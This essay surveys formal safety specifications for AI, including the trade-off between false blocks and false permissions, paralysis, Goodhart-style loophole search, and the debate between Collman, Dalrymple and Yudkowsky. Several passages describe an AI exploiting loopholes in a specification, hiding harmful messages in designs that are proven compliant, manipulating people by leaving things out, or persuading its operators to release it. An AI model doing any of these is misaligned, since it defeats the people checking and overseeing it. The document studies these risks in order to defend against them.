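# Strictness and usefulness in formal safety specifications for open-ended AI tasks

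## What a safety specification permits and what it forbids

A formal safety specification is a mathematical statement of which behaviours of an AI system are acceptable. Engineers routinely write such statements for robots, drones and medical-device software, then try to prove that the system meets them rather than only testing it. Some researchers want the same kind of proof for AI systems that write code, answer questions or run experiments, where nobody can list the tasks in advance. A specification strict enough to exclude every harmful action may also exclude most useful ones, and loosening it to allow useful work may let harm through. The severity of this trade-off depends on how well the specification separates harmless actions from harmful ones and on how many steps a task takes.

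### Specification, world model and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), divides the task of ensuring that an AI system is safe among three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

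A policy π is a rule that turns everything the system has observed and done so far into a probability distribution over its next action. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, because some uncertainty is Knightian, meaning nobody can assign it a single probability. The specification ψ gives each pair of policy and world model a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, which might be the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier computes or estimates this number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range. The paper grades specifications on a scale from the intuitions of human judges to a complete encoding of everything people might want, and proposes that acceptable risk ideally be chosen through collective deliberation.

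The verifier's proof applies only to the specification ψ and the world model m. A specification that mentions only physical injury gives no assurance about theft, however sound the proof. The world model can also leave out facts that matter. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to certify a system that designs drugs, because a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research directions but acknowledges that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct". Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least lets others inspect those beliefs.

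### The permitted set and its two errors

In this design, an output reaches the world only if the verifier approves it. A specification can therefore be pictured as a *permitted set*, the set of all actions or plans it allows. It can go wrong in two ways, by forbidding a harmless action (a *false block*) or by allowing a harmful one (a *false permission*).

Suppose a system could take 1,000 actions in some situation, and 900 of them are harmless. Specification A permits 300 actions, all of them harmless. Specification B permits 880, of which 20 are harmful. Specification C uses better information about the situation and permits 850, of which 2 are harmful.

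| Specification | Permitted | Harmless and permitted | False blocks | False permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 300 | 600 | 0 |
| B | 880 | 860 | 40 | 20 |
| C | 850 | 848 | 52 | 2 |

Moving from A to B *loosens* the specification, permitting 560 more harmless actions and 20 more harmful ones. Moving back *tightens* it and blocks those actions again. An operator who chose between A and B by coin toss each time would average 320 false blocks and 10 false permissions, and C has fewer of both.

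C removes 548 of A's 600 false blocks and 18 of B's 20 false permissions, and no mixture of A and B comes close to that. *Refining* a specification means redrawing the boundary in this way. C still allows 2 harmful actions, where A allows none, and it blocks 12 more harmless actions than B. Whether C is good enough also depends on things the table leaves out. If one of its two harmful actions releases a pathogen, an operator may well prefer A, and if the 300 actions that A permits are all trivial, A is nearly worthless.

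A is a *conservative* specification. Every action it permits is harmless, but it also forbids 600 of the 900 harmless actions, so satisfying it is sufficient for harmlessness but not necessary. A condition that was necessary but not sufficient would permit all 900 harmless actions and some harmful ones. The verifier can add more false blocks, because an action that satisfies the specification stays blocked if nobody finds the proof.

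A deployed product shows the same trade-off between errors, though the evidence is measured rates rather than a proof. Claude Code is a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, and in its "auto mode" a classifier checks riskier actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a fast first stage, instructed to err towards blocking, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage then rechecked the actions the first had flagged, which cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The 17% is a rough figure because it comes from only 52 dangerous actions, but the change is recognisably a move from A towards B.

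Anthropic later tried something closer to C. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the check with synthetic examples, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Across Apollo's attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw, misses fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The announcement gives no false-block rate for the strengthened version, so part of the improvement may have come from blocking more harmless work.

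### Why doing nothing can count as safe

Nothing so far requires the system to do any work. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines this gap precisely. It treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states (a program that halts repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. If a run violates a *safety* property, it does so at some identifiable point, after which no continuation can repair the violation. A *liveness* property can still be satisfied by some continuation, whatever has happened up to now. Informally, safety means that a bad thing never happens, and liveness means that a good thing eventually does. The paper proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

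Partial correctness is a safety property. It requires only that a program never finish with a wrong answer, so a program that never finishes satisfies it. To rule that out, the specification must also require termination, which is a liveness property.

A system can satisfy a specification that only forbids harmful acts by doing nothing, as long as inaction harms nobody. In motorway traffic, for example, a car that does nothing can harm people. The programming newsletter Computer Things makes the broader claim that a system satisfies all safety properties if it "just sits there and does nothing", which is a little too strong if taken literally. Alpern and Schneider count freedom from deadlock as a safety property, and a system that gets stuck violates it. Meeting a deadline is also a safety property, because the deadline passes at an identifiable point and nothing later can undo a failure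 to meet it.

Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly use "safety" in a broader sense than Alpern and Schneider, and several of their sample specifications require useful work. Their system for screening DNA orders must reject sequences that could help make pathogens, and identify and accept those that could benefit health. A screener that rejects everything would meet only the first requirement. A specification can therefore forbid idleness, but someone must then define the useful work as carefully as the harm, and there may be no policy that provably satisfies both requirements. Requiring usefulness doesn't rule out *paralysis*, where a specification leaves the system nothing useful to do, but it does make paralysis show up as a failure.

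### How caution about the world adds false blocks

Under the definition of a guaranteed safe system, the world model should cover every relevant future effect and, where feasible, over-approximate conservatively by including more possibilities than will occur. For example, nobody can predict a person's behaviour exactly, so the model may list several possibilities, and the verifier must check the specification against each one. An action passes only if it is acceptable in every case, so adding a case can shrink the set of permitted actions but never enlarge it. If the added case would never have happened, every harmless action it rules out is a false block.

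Roboticists call the extreme result the freezing robot problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that if a robot predicts too cautiously where each pedestrian might walk, its predictions together cover every route through the crowd. Performance suffers well before the robot stops completely. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites one study in which performance worsened threefold at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which robots did not freeze until density reached 0.55.

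An experiment in *Learning Resilient Behaviors for Navigation Under Uncertainty* (2019) comes close to isolating the cause. It tested one navigation network with no information about uncertainty, with a predictor's estimate of it, and with that estimate doubled. The controller was learned rather than verified, but doubling the estimate is a crude over-approximation, and it made the robot hesitate repeatedly at the entrance to a narrow corridor and never go in.

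More precise predictions do not always keep a robot from freezing. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* cites earlier work arguing that a robot with perfect knowledge of every pedestrian's path can still freeze if its planner does not model cooperation between the robot and people. Pedestrians make room for the robot, and a planner that ignores this rules out routes that would have opened up, however precise its predictions are.

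### Small errors over a long task

Most useful work takes many steps, and error rates that look small for one step grow quickly. Take a task with 50 necessary steps. Suppose that the specification falsely blocks each step with probability 2%, that any block ends the task, and that the blocks are independent of one another. The chance of finishing is then

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36,

or about 36%. Suppose instead that the system takes all 50 steps and that each carries an independent 0.1% chance of harm. The chance of at least one harm is

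1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or about 5%. Over 500 steps the first figure drops to roughly 0.004% and the second rises to 39%.

The completion rate depends much more on the assumption that steps are independent than the risk of harm does. Even if harms at different steps are correlated, the chance of at least one cannot exceed the sum of the chances at each step, which is 50 × 0.1% = 5%. But suppose nine tasks in ten never meet a false block, while each step of the tenth has a 20% chance of one. The average is still 2% per step, yet about 90% of tasks now finish instead of 36%. So the distribution of false blocks across tasks matters about as much as their average rate.

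Anthropic measured a false-block rate of 0.4% for its full pipeline. If every block ended the session and false blocks were independent, they would end about 18% of 50-action sessions and 87% of 500-action sessions. Anthropic's assistant instead receives a reason with each refusal and can try another route, because Anthropic considers ending the session each time a serious problem on long tasks.

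A proof does not prevent this compounding either. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a policy proven to satisfy its specification over n steps, with a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Confidence that the policy satisfies the specification in the real world is then at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, a lower bound that falls as the task gets longer. Certifying one plan at a time has a related weakness. *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty* (2017) describes a robot that may change course as it learns more. The collision risk of its current path is always below ε, but its risk over the whole journey can still exceed ε. A limit on the risk of the whole journey has to apply to the policy that chooses the paths.

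The nearest evidence on whether a constant, independent risk is realistic concerns AI agents failing at tasks for any reason. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that the constant-risk model fit reasonably well to results that the research organisation METR had collected on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. Task length was measured by the time a human needs. On this model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, and an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks reaches 99% reliability only on tasks of under a minute.

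In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton found that every model's risk of failure falls as the task proceeds. That interpretation is now also in doubt. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same curve, because the long tasks that agents complete are disproportionately the easy ones. Repeated runs of the same task can partly distinguish the two explanations. In METR's data, Zhao found no clear case of a falling risk in such runs, and for five recent models in the older of two data releases the runs suggested a rising one, under assumptions that the data cannot verify. The 36% is therefore best treated as a consequence of assuming independence rather than as a forecast.

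### From controllers to advice

Specifying safety for a controller is often manageable. A specification for a drone can require that its position and speed stay within a certain region, and instruments can measure both. Dalrymple and colleagues call writing such specifications routine, but say the work gets harder as systems operate in more general and open-ended settings. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice.

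The first obstacle is that a robust specification needs a very detailed model of the world in which people act on the chatbot's advice, because whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and in what circumstances. "Take an aspirin" is harmless advice for most people but dangerous for someone with a bleeding ulcer. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from the system, which is difficult when its internals are opaque.

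The boundaries of "harm" are also vague. As a starting point, the paper offers a definition that gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and the situation a default utility representing what is normal. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some alternative would have led to a better one. If a patient follows the chatbot's advice and ends up at 0.6, where different advice would have brought 0.8, the advice did harm if the default is 0.7 but not if it is 0.5. Somebody has to choose that default, assign the utilities and work out what the alternative advice would have led to, for every conversation the chatbot might have. The paper describes doing this in a complex world model as, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

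A conservative rule avoids most of this. If the chatbot declines every question about health, it will give no harmful medical advice, but it will also falsely block ordinary questions about aspirin. The other option is a proxy, something easier to define and measure that usually goes along with harm. Proxies tend to stop tracking what they stand for once a system optimises against them, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. In the earlier example, a system that picked at random from B's 880 permitted actions would choose a harmful one about 2% of the time. A capable planner may choose harmful actions far more often if the 20 harmful ones happen to score well on its task. This is why Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a specification may need to be highly accurate when the system it governs has strong planning abilities.

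## The case that general-purpose systems have no acceptable middle ground

The sceptics accept that some specifications separate harm from useful work quite well, but they argue that none does so for systems people want to use for almost anything. In their view, a specification strict enough to trust would rule out too much of the work these systems are wanted for, and one loose enough to be worth having would allow some action that nobody could accept. In terms of the earlier example, they believe that general-purpose systems have specifications like A and B but none like C.

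### A safe oracle with nothing to do

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, named the objection in 2016 in *Safe but useless*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia about AI alignment. He compares a safety measure to safety scissors. Scissors just sharp enough to cut paper can still do some damage if someone tries hard enough. Wrapping the blades in foam rubber removes the danger, but then the scissors can't cut paper. They might still cut clay, but that only helps if someone can name something very useful to do by cutting clay.

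His AI example is an oracle, a system that only answers questions. Its operators let it report only whether a given theorem follows from the axioms of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics. A separate proof checker sends out the answer as a single yes-or-no bit. The system could still hide that a theorem is provable, but people could very likely trust a "yes", and one bit gives the system little chance to persuade anyone to let it out. But nobody knows how to save the world by sometimes learning for certain that a theorem is provable. For anyone who wants to study the problem mathematically, the entry recommends a rock as the ideal model of an agent with maximum safety and minimum usefulness.

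"Save the world" is a demanding standard. Mathematicians would be delighted with such an oracle, and it is useless only to someone who needs AI to prevent a catastrophe. Yudkowsky's later essay *AGI Ruin* explains that he sets the bar so high because he sees no way for everyone to retreat to solving only safe, weak problems. He adds that he is describing what people are not on course to solve in practice, not what is impossible in principle. A company deciding whether a verified assistant is worth its price can use a lower standard, which the same specification may meet.

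Yudkowsky's example also treats the size of an output as if it were the system's influence over it. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the framework paper, separates the two and proposes proving both that a solution is correct and that it is the only one. The output might then be a design hundreds of pages long, but the system's own influence on it is at most one bit, because the system can only supply the unique answer or decline. Where proving uniqueness is too hard, the paper suggests capping the information that the system's choice among solutions could carry. This approach allows much more useful work than Yudkowsky's example does, but the task must still have only one acceptable answer, or nearly one, and requests for advice rarely do. If the specification is wrong, its unique solution may also be harmful.

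### Caution across many candidate specifications

When Dalrymple and colleagues announced their framework on the Alignment Forum in 2024, Joe Collman, an AI safety researcher, replied that he had seen no plausible case for a specification that was both sufficient for safety and achievable. His comments, collected on LessWrong as *All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*, led to an exchange with the paper's first author, David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad.

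If nobody knows which specification is right, a system could act cautiously enough to be safe under a whole distribution of them. Collman expected this to end in paralysis, and a small calculation shows how it could. Suppose each candidate specification wrongly forbids 10% of the 900 harmless actions from the earlier example, independently of the others. If an action must satisfy 20 candidates at once, about 109 harmless actions remain on average. With 100 candidates, the average falls to 0.02, so the system usually has no harmless action left.

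That result depends heavily on the candidates being independent. If every candidate forbids the same 10%, 810 harmless actions remain allowed however many candidates there are. Collman's argument is therefore strongest when the candidates reflect very different ideas of harm, which is more likely when they have to cover everything a general-purpose system might be asked to do.

Collman wrote that, depending on the setup, a paralysed system might keep the world locked into some least-harmful path rather than do nothing. A specification that counts only the harm the system causes will favour doing nothing, but one that counts any harm in the world gives a capable system a reason to steer events and then hold them in place. A world in which nobody travels, for example, has no traffic deaths. Collman added that "least harmful" would not mean utopia, because the specifications describe what is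 safe and not what anyone wants.

Dalrymple agreed that the most likely failure was a system that does nothing. In *A list of core AI safety problems* he proposes only to "de-pessimize", that is, to specify the absence of a catastrophe and perhaps a handful of bounded tasks, such as supplying clean water, rather than everything people value. He thought some ambitious tasks, such as having robots install solar panels under tight rules, could probably avoid paralysis. But he said they would not end the period of acute risk from AI, which is a large concession by Yudkowsky's standard.

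Dalrymple had a more technical answer to lock-in. The system should take all the futures that are possible under its world model, keep only those in which its goal comes about, and choose the intervention whose outcomes diverge least from that set. Suppose the goal is to give a town clean water, and the mayor wins the next election in half of the futures with clean water. If relative entropy is the measure of divergence, a plan that supplies the water but also makes the mayor 99% likely to win gets a penalty of about 0.92 bits for that one side effect. Locking the town into a single path would fix hundreds of such facts, and for independent facts the penalties add up. As a fail-safe, he also proposed utility functions that ignore outcomes after a certain date.

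Collman argued that the penalty would also discourage good changes. No specification captures everything people care about, so it leaves out many facts that people would like to be highly likely. In the example, a plan that raised the chance of the town's hospital staying open from 50% to 99% would incur the same 0.92-bit penalty. He also doubted that a limit on risk, such as the one catastrophe per millennium that Dalrymple had mentioned, would help much, because most ways of avoiding catastrophe as the specification defines it might still be highly undesirable. A utility function that stops at a certain date also seems to give up any guarantee about what happens afterwards.

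The objection to the penalty is correct, but it proves less than it may seem to. Dalrymple's objective keeps the probabilities of unlisted facts close to what they would have been anyway in a world that met the goal. The hospital keeps its ordinary chance of survival, which is tolerable if it was tolerable before. This answer to lock-in seems sound in theory, provided that somebody can build a world model good enough to estimate those probabilities, but it gives up any help beyond the stated goal. The objection about dates seems to me harder to answer, because a system can do harm that appears only after the period its utility function covers.

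### Good and bad influence on a mind

To test the approach, Collman asked what specification would let a system radically change his ideas without letting it drive him insane, and why anyone should think such a specification could be found. A good teacher and a skilled manipulator both change what a person believes, and they may use many of the same sentences. Dalrymple had discussed formalising the boundaries between people and their surroundings, so that a system could be forbidden to violate those boundaries. Collman thought this achievable but clearly insufficient, because it does not distinguish desirable mental influences from undesirable ones. He concluded that an adequate safety specification would not be much easier to find than a full specification of human values, a goal researchers call ambitious value alignment.

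Dalrymple largely agreed about chatbots. He was discussing systems at "ASL-4" or above, a label from Anthropic's scale of AI safety levels for systems considerably more dangerous than those of 2024. He wrote that until someone solves ambitious value alignment, such systems should influence people's minds only by achieving goals that people had agreed on beforehand. General-purpose chatbots at that level would have to wait, though he thought world-changing economic growth was possible without them. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* likewise concedes that natural language is too open a domain for a formal safety specification to seem tractable. The sceptics and these two defenders therefore agree that no acceptable specification is in sight for conversation with very capable systems, but they disagree about how much valuable work remains if conversation is excluded.

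Even if conversation is banned, Dalrymple himself pointed out, a malicious system could hide harmful messages in irrelevant details of an engineering design and then prove that the design meets its specification. He expected to reduce this risk to an acceptable level by training the system with a GFlowNet objective, which teaches it to sample from many good solutions rather than settle on one. He thought this would penalise needless complexity and any suspicious preference among equally complex designs. He hoped to fund an experiment on the idea by the end of 2025.

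Collman replied that a system can also manipulate people by strategically leaving out information, which need not make a design more complex. An experiment that found no hidden messages would show only that nobody had yet found a way the system was unsafe, and he did not think this should be called "guaranteed safe". He was sceptical of any guarantee based on reducing one simple property. Reducing it to an extreme might make a system safe, but he would then expect the system to do nothing useful.

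I think the most important claim in the exchange was one he added as an aside. He said that a complexity penalty would probably remove helpful behaviour along with harmful behaviour, and that he did not believe a system could help in ways people had not considered and also be incapable of producing harm.

### What a capable planner finds in a loose specification

If an operator responds by loosening the specification, Goodhart's law gives reason to worry about even a few false permissions. Specification B permits 880 actions, of which 20 are harmful. Assume that the system always takes the permitted action that scores highest on its task, and that scores are normally distributed within the harmful and harmless groups. If the two groups score equally well on average, the system does harm about 2% of the time, the same as if it chose at random. With the same permitted set, that rises to nearly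 30% if harmful actions score one standard deviation higher on average, and to about 85% if they score two standard deviations higher.

Harmful actions can easily score higher than harmless ones, because the shortcuts a careful person would avoid are often the quickest ways to finish a job. The problem also gets worse as planners become more capable. A planner that considers only ten of the 880 actions will usually miss all 20 harmful ones, while one that considers every action will find them all.

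Andrew Dickson (2024) argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs about AI systems in the physical world would at best cover rough approximations over short periods. A defender of formal methods replied that engineers already have precise rules for bridges, and that a proof language could certify that a design follows them. But those rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. Another commenter answered that someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could follow every modern design principle and still build one that does, by searching for the places where the principles fail to ensure a sound bridge.

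The defender agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, and wanted proofs that cover every attack available to a specified class of them. Such proofs would work for that class, but somebody has to define it, and an AI planner may find an attack the definition doesn't cover. Widening the class to be safe rules out more designs, including sound ones.

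How hard a system searches for loopholes depends partly on how developers train it. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a system is more likely to exploit a helper model that checks it if the helper's verdicts serve as its training signal, or if it is aware of its situation. Exploitation is less likely when the training goal is largely independent of the helper's output. So the 85% figure describes a system under strong pressure to use any loophole B leaves open, and developers have some control over that pressure. They have less control over the system's ability, which is what people want it for.

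Restricting a system to answering questions offers less protection than it seems to. In his 2024 talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues that once a company releases a question-answering tool, somebody will ask it which action would be best, request the answer as a sequence of robot commands, and put the request in a loop. A specification that permits the answer then in effect permits the action. Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one method among several, but he expects machine learning to outperform explicitly written software at the things machine learning does best. If he is right, verified software will be unable to do some of the most valuable work, and people will use unverified systems for it.

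### What the impossibility results prove

Some critics go further and argue that an adequate specification is mathematically impossible. In a separate discussion with Collman, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said that the top level on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, a complete encoding of everything people might want, seems impossible for a general-purpose system even in theory. Among other things, he said, it would require solving the halting problem, which means determining for any program whether it eventually stops. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this.

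Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, build on Turing's proof. Their result concerns any system that can decline to answer, so it bears directly on cautious checkers. They use four definitions:

- An AI system takes an instance of a task and either solves it or abstains.
- The system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer.
- A group of people trusts the system if they assume that it is accurate.
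- The system reasons at human level if, for every instance that a human can provably solve, it has some chance of solving that instance too.

According to the theorem, no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. For a given system A, the proof constructs a program G such that A must abstain from judging whether G always halts. G takes as input a program P and a record of A's reasoning about P. If the record is a genuine run in which A concludes that P always halts, G runs P on that same input and returns something different from P's output. Otherwise G stops immediately.

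If A is accurate, G always halts, because it runs P only when A has correctly certified that P halts. But A can never certify that G halts. If it did, someone could feed G to itself together with the record of that certification. G would then run G on that input and return something different from its own output, which is impossible. So anyone who trusts A can prove in a few lines that G halts, but A must abstain on G.

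Panigrahy and Sharan extend the argument to checking whether a program ever enters a harmful state, as long as the checker always halts and never enters one. The argument also holds under a much weaker standard of accuracy, where A may attach probabilities to its answers and these need only be within 0.25 of the truth. There is still a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99 and on which A always abstains. They also show that the problem occurs in finite settings by constructing searches through a graph of size T in which A abstains unless it runs for almost T steps, even though a short proof gives the answer.

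In the terms of the earlier example, a checker with no false permissions must have some false blocks, including some cases that people can see are harmless. The theorem does not establish how many. G is an unusual program, built to refer to the system that judges it, and Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that the system could still solve a vast number of interesting instances. They also speculate that self-reference may become less rare as systems grow more general, since a general-purpose system may well call itself. Even so, an operator could block every program that refers to its own checker and lose very little usefulness.

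A different argument concerns the definition of harm. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, treats the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless as a random variable O, with entropy H(O), the average amount of information needed to settle a case. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of this a specification I supplies. The claim is that

I(O; I) < H(O)

for every specification, so that no formal account of harm can ever be complete.

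The proof is only a sketch, and it has a gap. Young argues that harm is external to the specification and must therefore contain information that the specification lacks. This does not follow, since a photocopy is external to its original yet can contain all the same information. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) restates the inequality for ambiguous concepts and derives it from externality and the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. That theorem shows only that the specification can supply at most H(O), not that it must supply less.

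Young's example of medical triage is more persuasive. If doctors must choose between treating five people with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries, people disagree about which choice minimises harm. A specification can't match a verdict that people haven't agreed on, but it can leave every such case to the doctors, which would cause some false blocks.

### Incomplete definitions and unforeseen help

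A specification can be sufficient for safety even if every definition of harm is incomplete. Young proposes the ratio I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of how well a specification captures harm, and calls systems with a lower ratio more dangerous. By my calculation, specification A from the earlier example scores about 0.12 and B about 0.47, even though A permits no harmful actions and B permits 20. A scores lower only because it forbids so many harmless actions, and the ratio counts both false blocks and false permissions as missing information. Young concludes that researchers should build systems that operate safely despite incomplete specifications, and the later paper proposes hardware limits on a machine's speed, force and reach, which don't require a theory of harm to work.

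The open question is whether a condition sufficient for safety must also be useless. Machines that make DNA to order are a good test, because the critics chose them as an example of something nobody could prove safe. Dickson thinks predicting whether a virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level. Hatfield-Dodds thought proving synthesised DNA safe for humans would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

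*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a guarantee requires less than a prediction. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one would check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, modelling a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, to see whether any pair could let the virus in. This is still far beyond present methods, as the co-author admits, and it would also block some helpful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. But it would still permit many sequences, so this conservative specification is probably far from useless. It covers only infection, however, and a sequence that codes for a toxin can hurt people without any virus entering a cell.

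The critics' case therefore depends on Collman's claim that permitting unforeseen help also permits unforeseen harm. This claim is not true in every case. For example, a specification might require a program to return its input in ascending order, use a fixed amount of memory and never access the network. A verifier could approve a sorting method nobody has ever imagined, because it checks only the result and the side effects. Much of the ingenuity people want from AI involves finding new ways to reach familiar goals.

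The claim is much stronger when the effects are new. A specification can forbid all unlisted effects, which blocks unforeseen benefits, or allow them, which permits unforeseen harms. To do better, the checker needs some feature that distinguishes the benefits from the harms. For a startling new argument, as for advice to take an aspirin, that feature may be a fact about the recipient that the checker has no access to.

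A specification can sometimes limit new effects without judging whether they are harmful. If a proof shows that an experiment's products stay inside a sealed laboratory, the checker can permit the experiment without knowing whether it will produce a medicine or a poison. But a medicine can't help anyone until it leaves the laboratory, and someone has to decide whether the product is a medicine or a poison when it is released.

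## The case for specifying narrow tasks first

Advocates of formal guarantees can accept much of the sceptics' argument, because it concerns systems that people may ask for almost anything. A machine that does one job has fewer ways to hurt anyone, so its designers have a better chance of listing them all. Advocates want to start with such jobs, and they expect many to be valuable long before anyone can write a safety specification for a general assistant.

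Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish task-specific services from general-purpose assistants. For a self-driving car, the specification can combine rules of lawful driving with a ban on causing physical harm. For automated medical research, it can limit how dangerous the resulting molecules may be. A general-purpose assistant may instead need a broad definition of harm, which raises problems about defaults and utilities.

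### Eight levels of specification

The framework paper ranks specifications from level 0 to level 7 by how much safety each would provide if someone got it to work. A delivery drone illustrates the differences.

| Level | What serves as the specification | For a delivery drone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The drone flies, and nobody has said what is acceptable |
| 1 | The intuitions of a pool of human judges | Judges watch some flights and rate how safe they look |
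| 2 | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | "Don't endanger anyone", as a language model understands it |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Stay below 100 metres and 10 metres away from mapped buildings |
| 4 | Formal logic in which neural networks supply some concepts | Stay 10 metres away from any person, where a network decides what counts as a person |
| 5 | Many formal parts that AI writes and people audit | A long flight rulebook that people have read rule by rule |
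| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | Never cause an injury, with formal definitions of "cause" and "injury" |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context | Also respect privacy, keep quiet at night and refuse parcels that nobody should deliver |

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode works at roughly level 2, since it applies instructions written in ordinary language. At level 3, instruments can measure everything the rules mention, so a proof means what it appears to mean. At level 4, the proof covers only what the network labels a person. If the network overlooks someone lying in long grass, the drone can fly straight at them without breaking its specification. But level 4 also permits more useful flights, because a drone that can't detect people would have to avoid every place where they might be.

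The argument for narrow tasks is that the lower levels are good enough for them. A drone hurts people mainly by hitting them or dropping things on them, so a few rules at levels 3 and 4 cover most of the danger. Those rules would cover almost none of the harm an assistant could do with access to someone's email and bank account.

Some tasks need very little specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that a computer lets nobody log in without the right credentials, that an AI chip stops working outside a given region or after a set date, and that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. Steve Omohundro, a co-author, explained in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that nobody was proposing to work out automatically which sequences are safe. A biosafety board might draw up a list of approved sequences, and the proof would show that the machine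 makes nothing else. This very conservative specification falsely blocks every harmless new sequence until the board approves it, and falsely permits any dangerous sequence the board approves by mistake.

Translating a program from C into Rust, the first worked example in the framework paper, loses much less. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to be free of certain classes of security flaw. The old program supplies most of the specification, so nobody has to write down what it is for. But a faithful translation also preserves any mistake outside the listed classes. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"), and a proof that the two programs match establishes only the first.

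Other worked examples are harder to specify. A household robot must clean rooms and fetch things while "ensuring no harm comes to humans", so its specification still has to define harm in general. A task's narrowness therefore depends on what could go wrong during it, and housework may be less narrow than translating a million lines of code.

### Specifying the whole vehicle

A self-driving car relies on an object detector, typically a neural network that turns camera images into labels such as "cyclist". Nobody can state formally which arrangements of pixels show a cyclist, so nobody can prove that the detector always recognises one. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifying the car as a whole instead, an approach that co-author Sanjit Seshia has developed. Collisions depend on positions and speeds, which engineers can describe exactly.

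The engineers can then work backwards to find which of the detector's errors could cause a collision. If the car brakes for dogs and children alike, it does not matter whether the detector confuses them. If the car needs 40 metres to stop, missing an obstacle at 150 metres is harmless as long as the detector finds it well before the car is 40 metres away. The engineers still have no definition of a cyclist, but they now have a requirement for the detector that they can at least test. Seshia's group has proposed ways to automatically infer such requirements, which are known as interface contracts.

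A second sensor makes the requirement easier to meet. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle only once in a million. But fog may blind both at once, and without independence the joint rate could be as high as one in 1,000. Assurance therefore combines a proof that the car is safe if its sensors perform well enough with test evidence that they do.

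Specifying safety for the whole system works for a car because the harm is easier to define than the job of each part. For an assistant, the whole system includes the user and everything the user later does with the advice. No measurable quantity like the distance to an obstacle shows whether a conversation has gone badly.

### Robots that install solar panels

The solar-panel robots are a more ambitious example, and Dalrymple thought they could probably avoid paralysis. They would install panels without harming animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, and would talk to people only through a highly structured script.

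He described the robots in a single sentence. A usable specification would need much more detail, including two requirements he left implicit: finishing the job and not injuring anyone.

| Requirement | What the specification must settle | Useful behaviour it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Install working panels | What counts as finished, such as mountings that survive a given wind speed | Improvised installations that work but do not fit the definition |
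| Injure nobody | How close a moving robot may come to a person, and how fast people might move | Working shoulder to shoulder with a human crew |
| Damage no animals | Which animals count, and how the sensors detect them | Clearing a wasps' nest, or working near nesting birds |
| Change no existing structure irreversibly | Which changes count as reversible | Strengthening a weak roof or removing a disused chimney |
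| Speak only from the script | Every permitted sentence, and when a robot may use it | Discussing whether panels are worth the money, or warning of a danger nobody anticipated |

The details of the rule about structures matter a great deal. Taken literally, the rule forbids drilling a bolt hole, which would rule out most roofs and leave the robots to work in open fields. An exception for bolt holes would allow roofs again, but the specification would then also have to forbid drilling through a water pipe.

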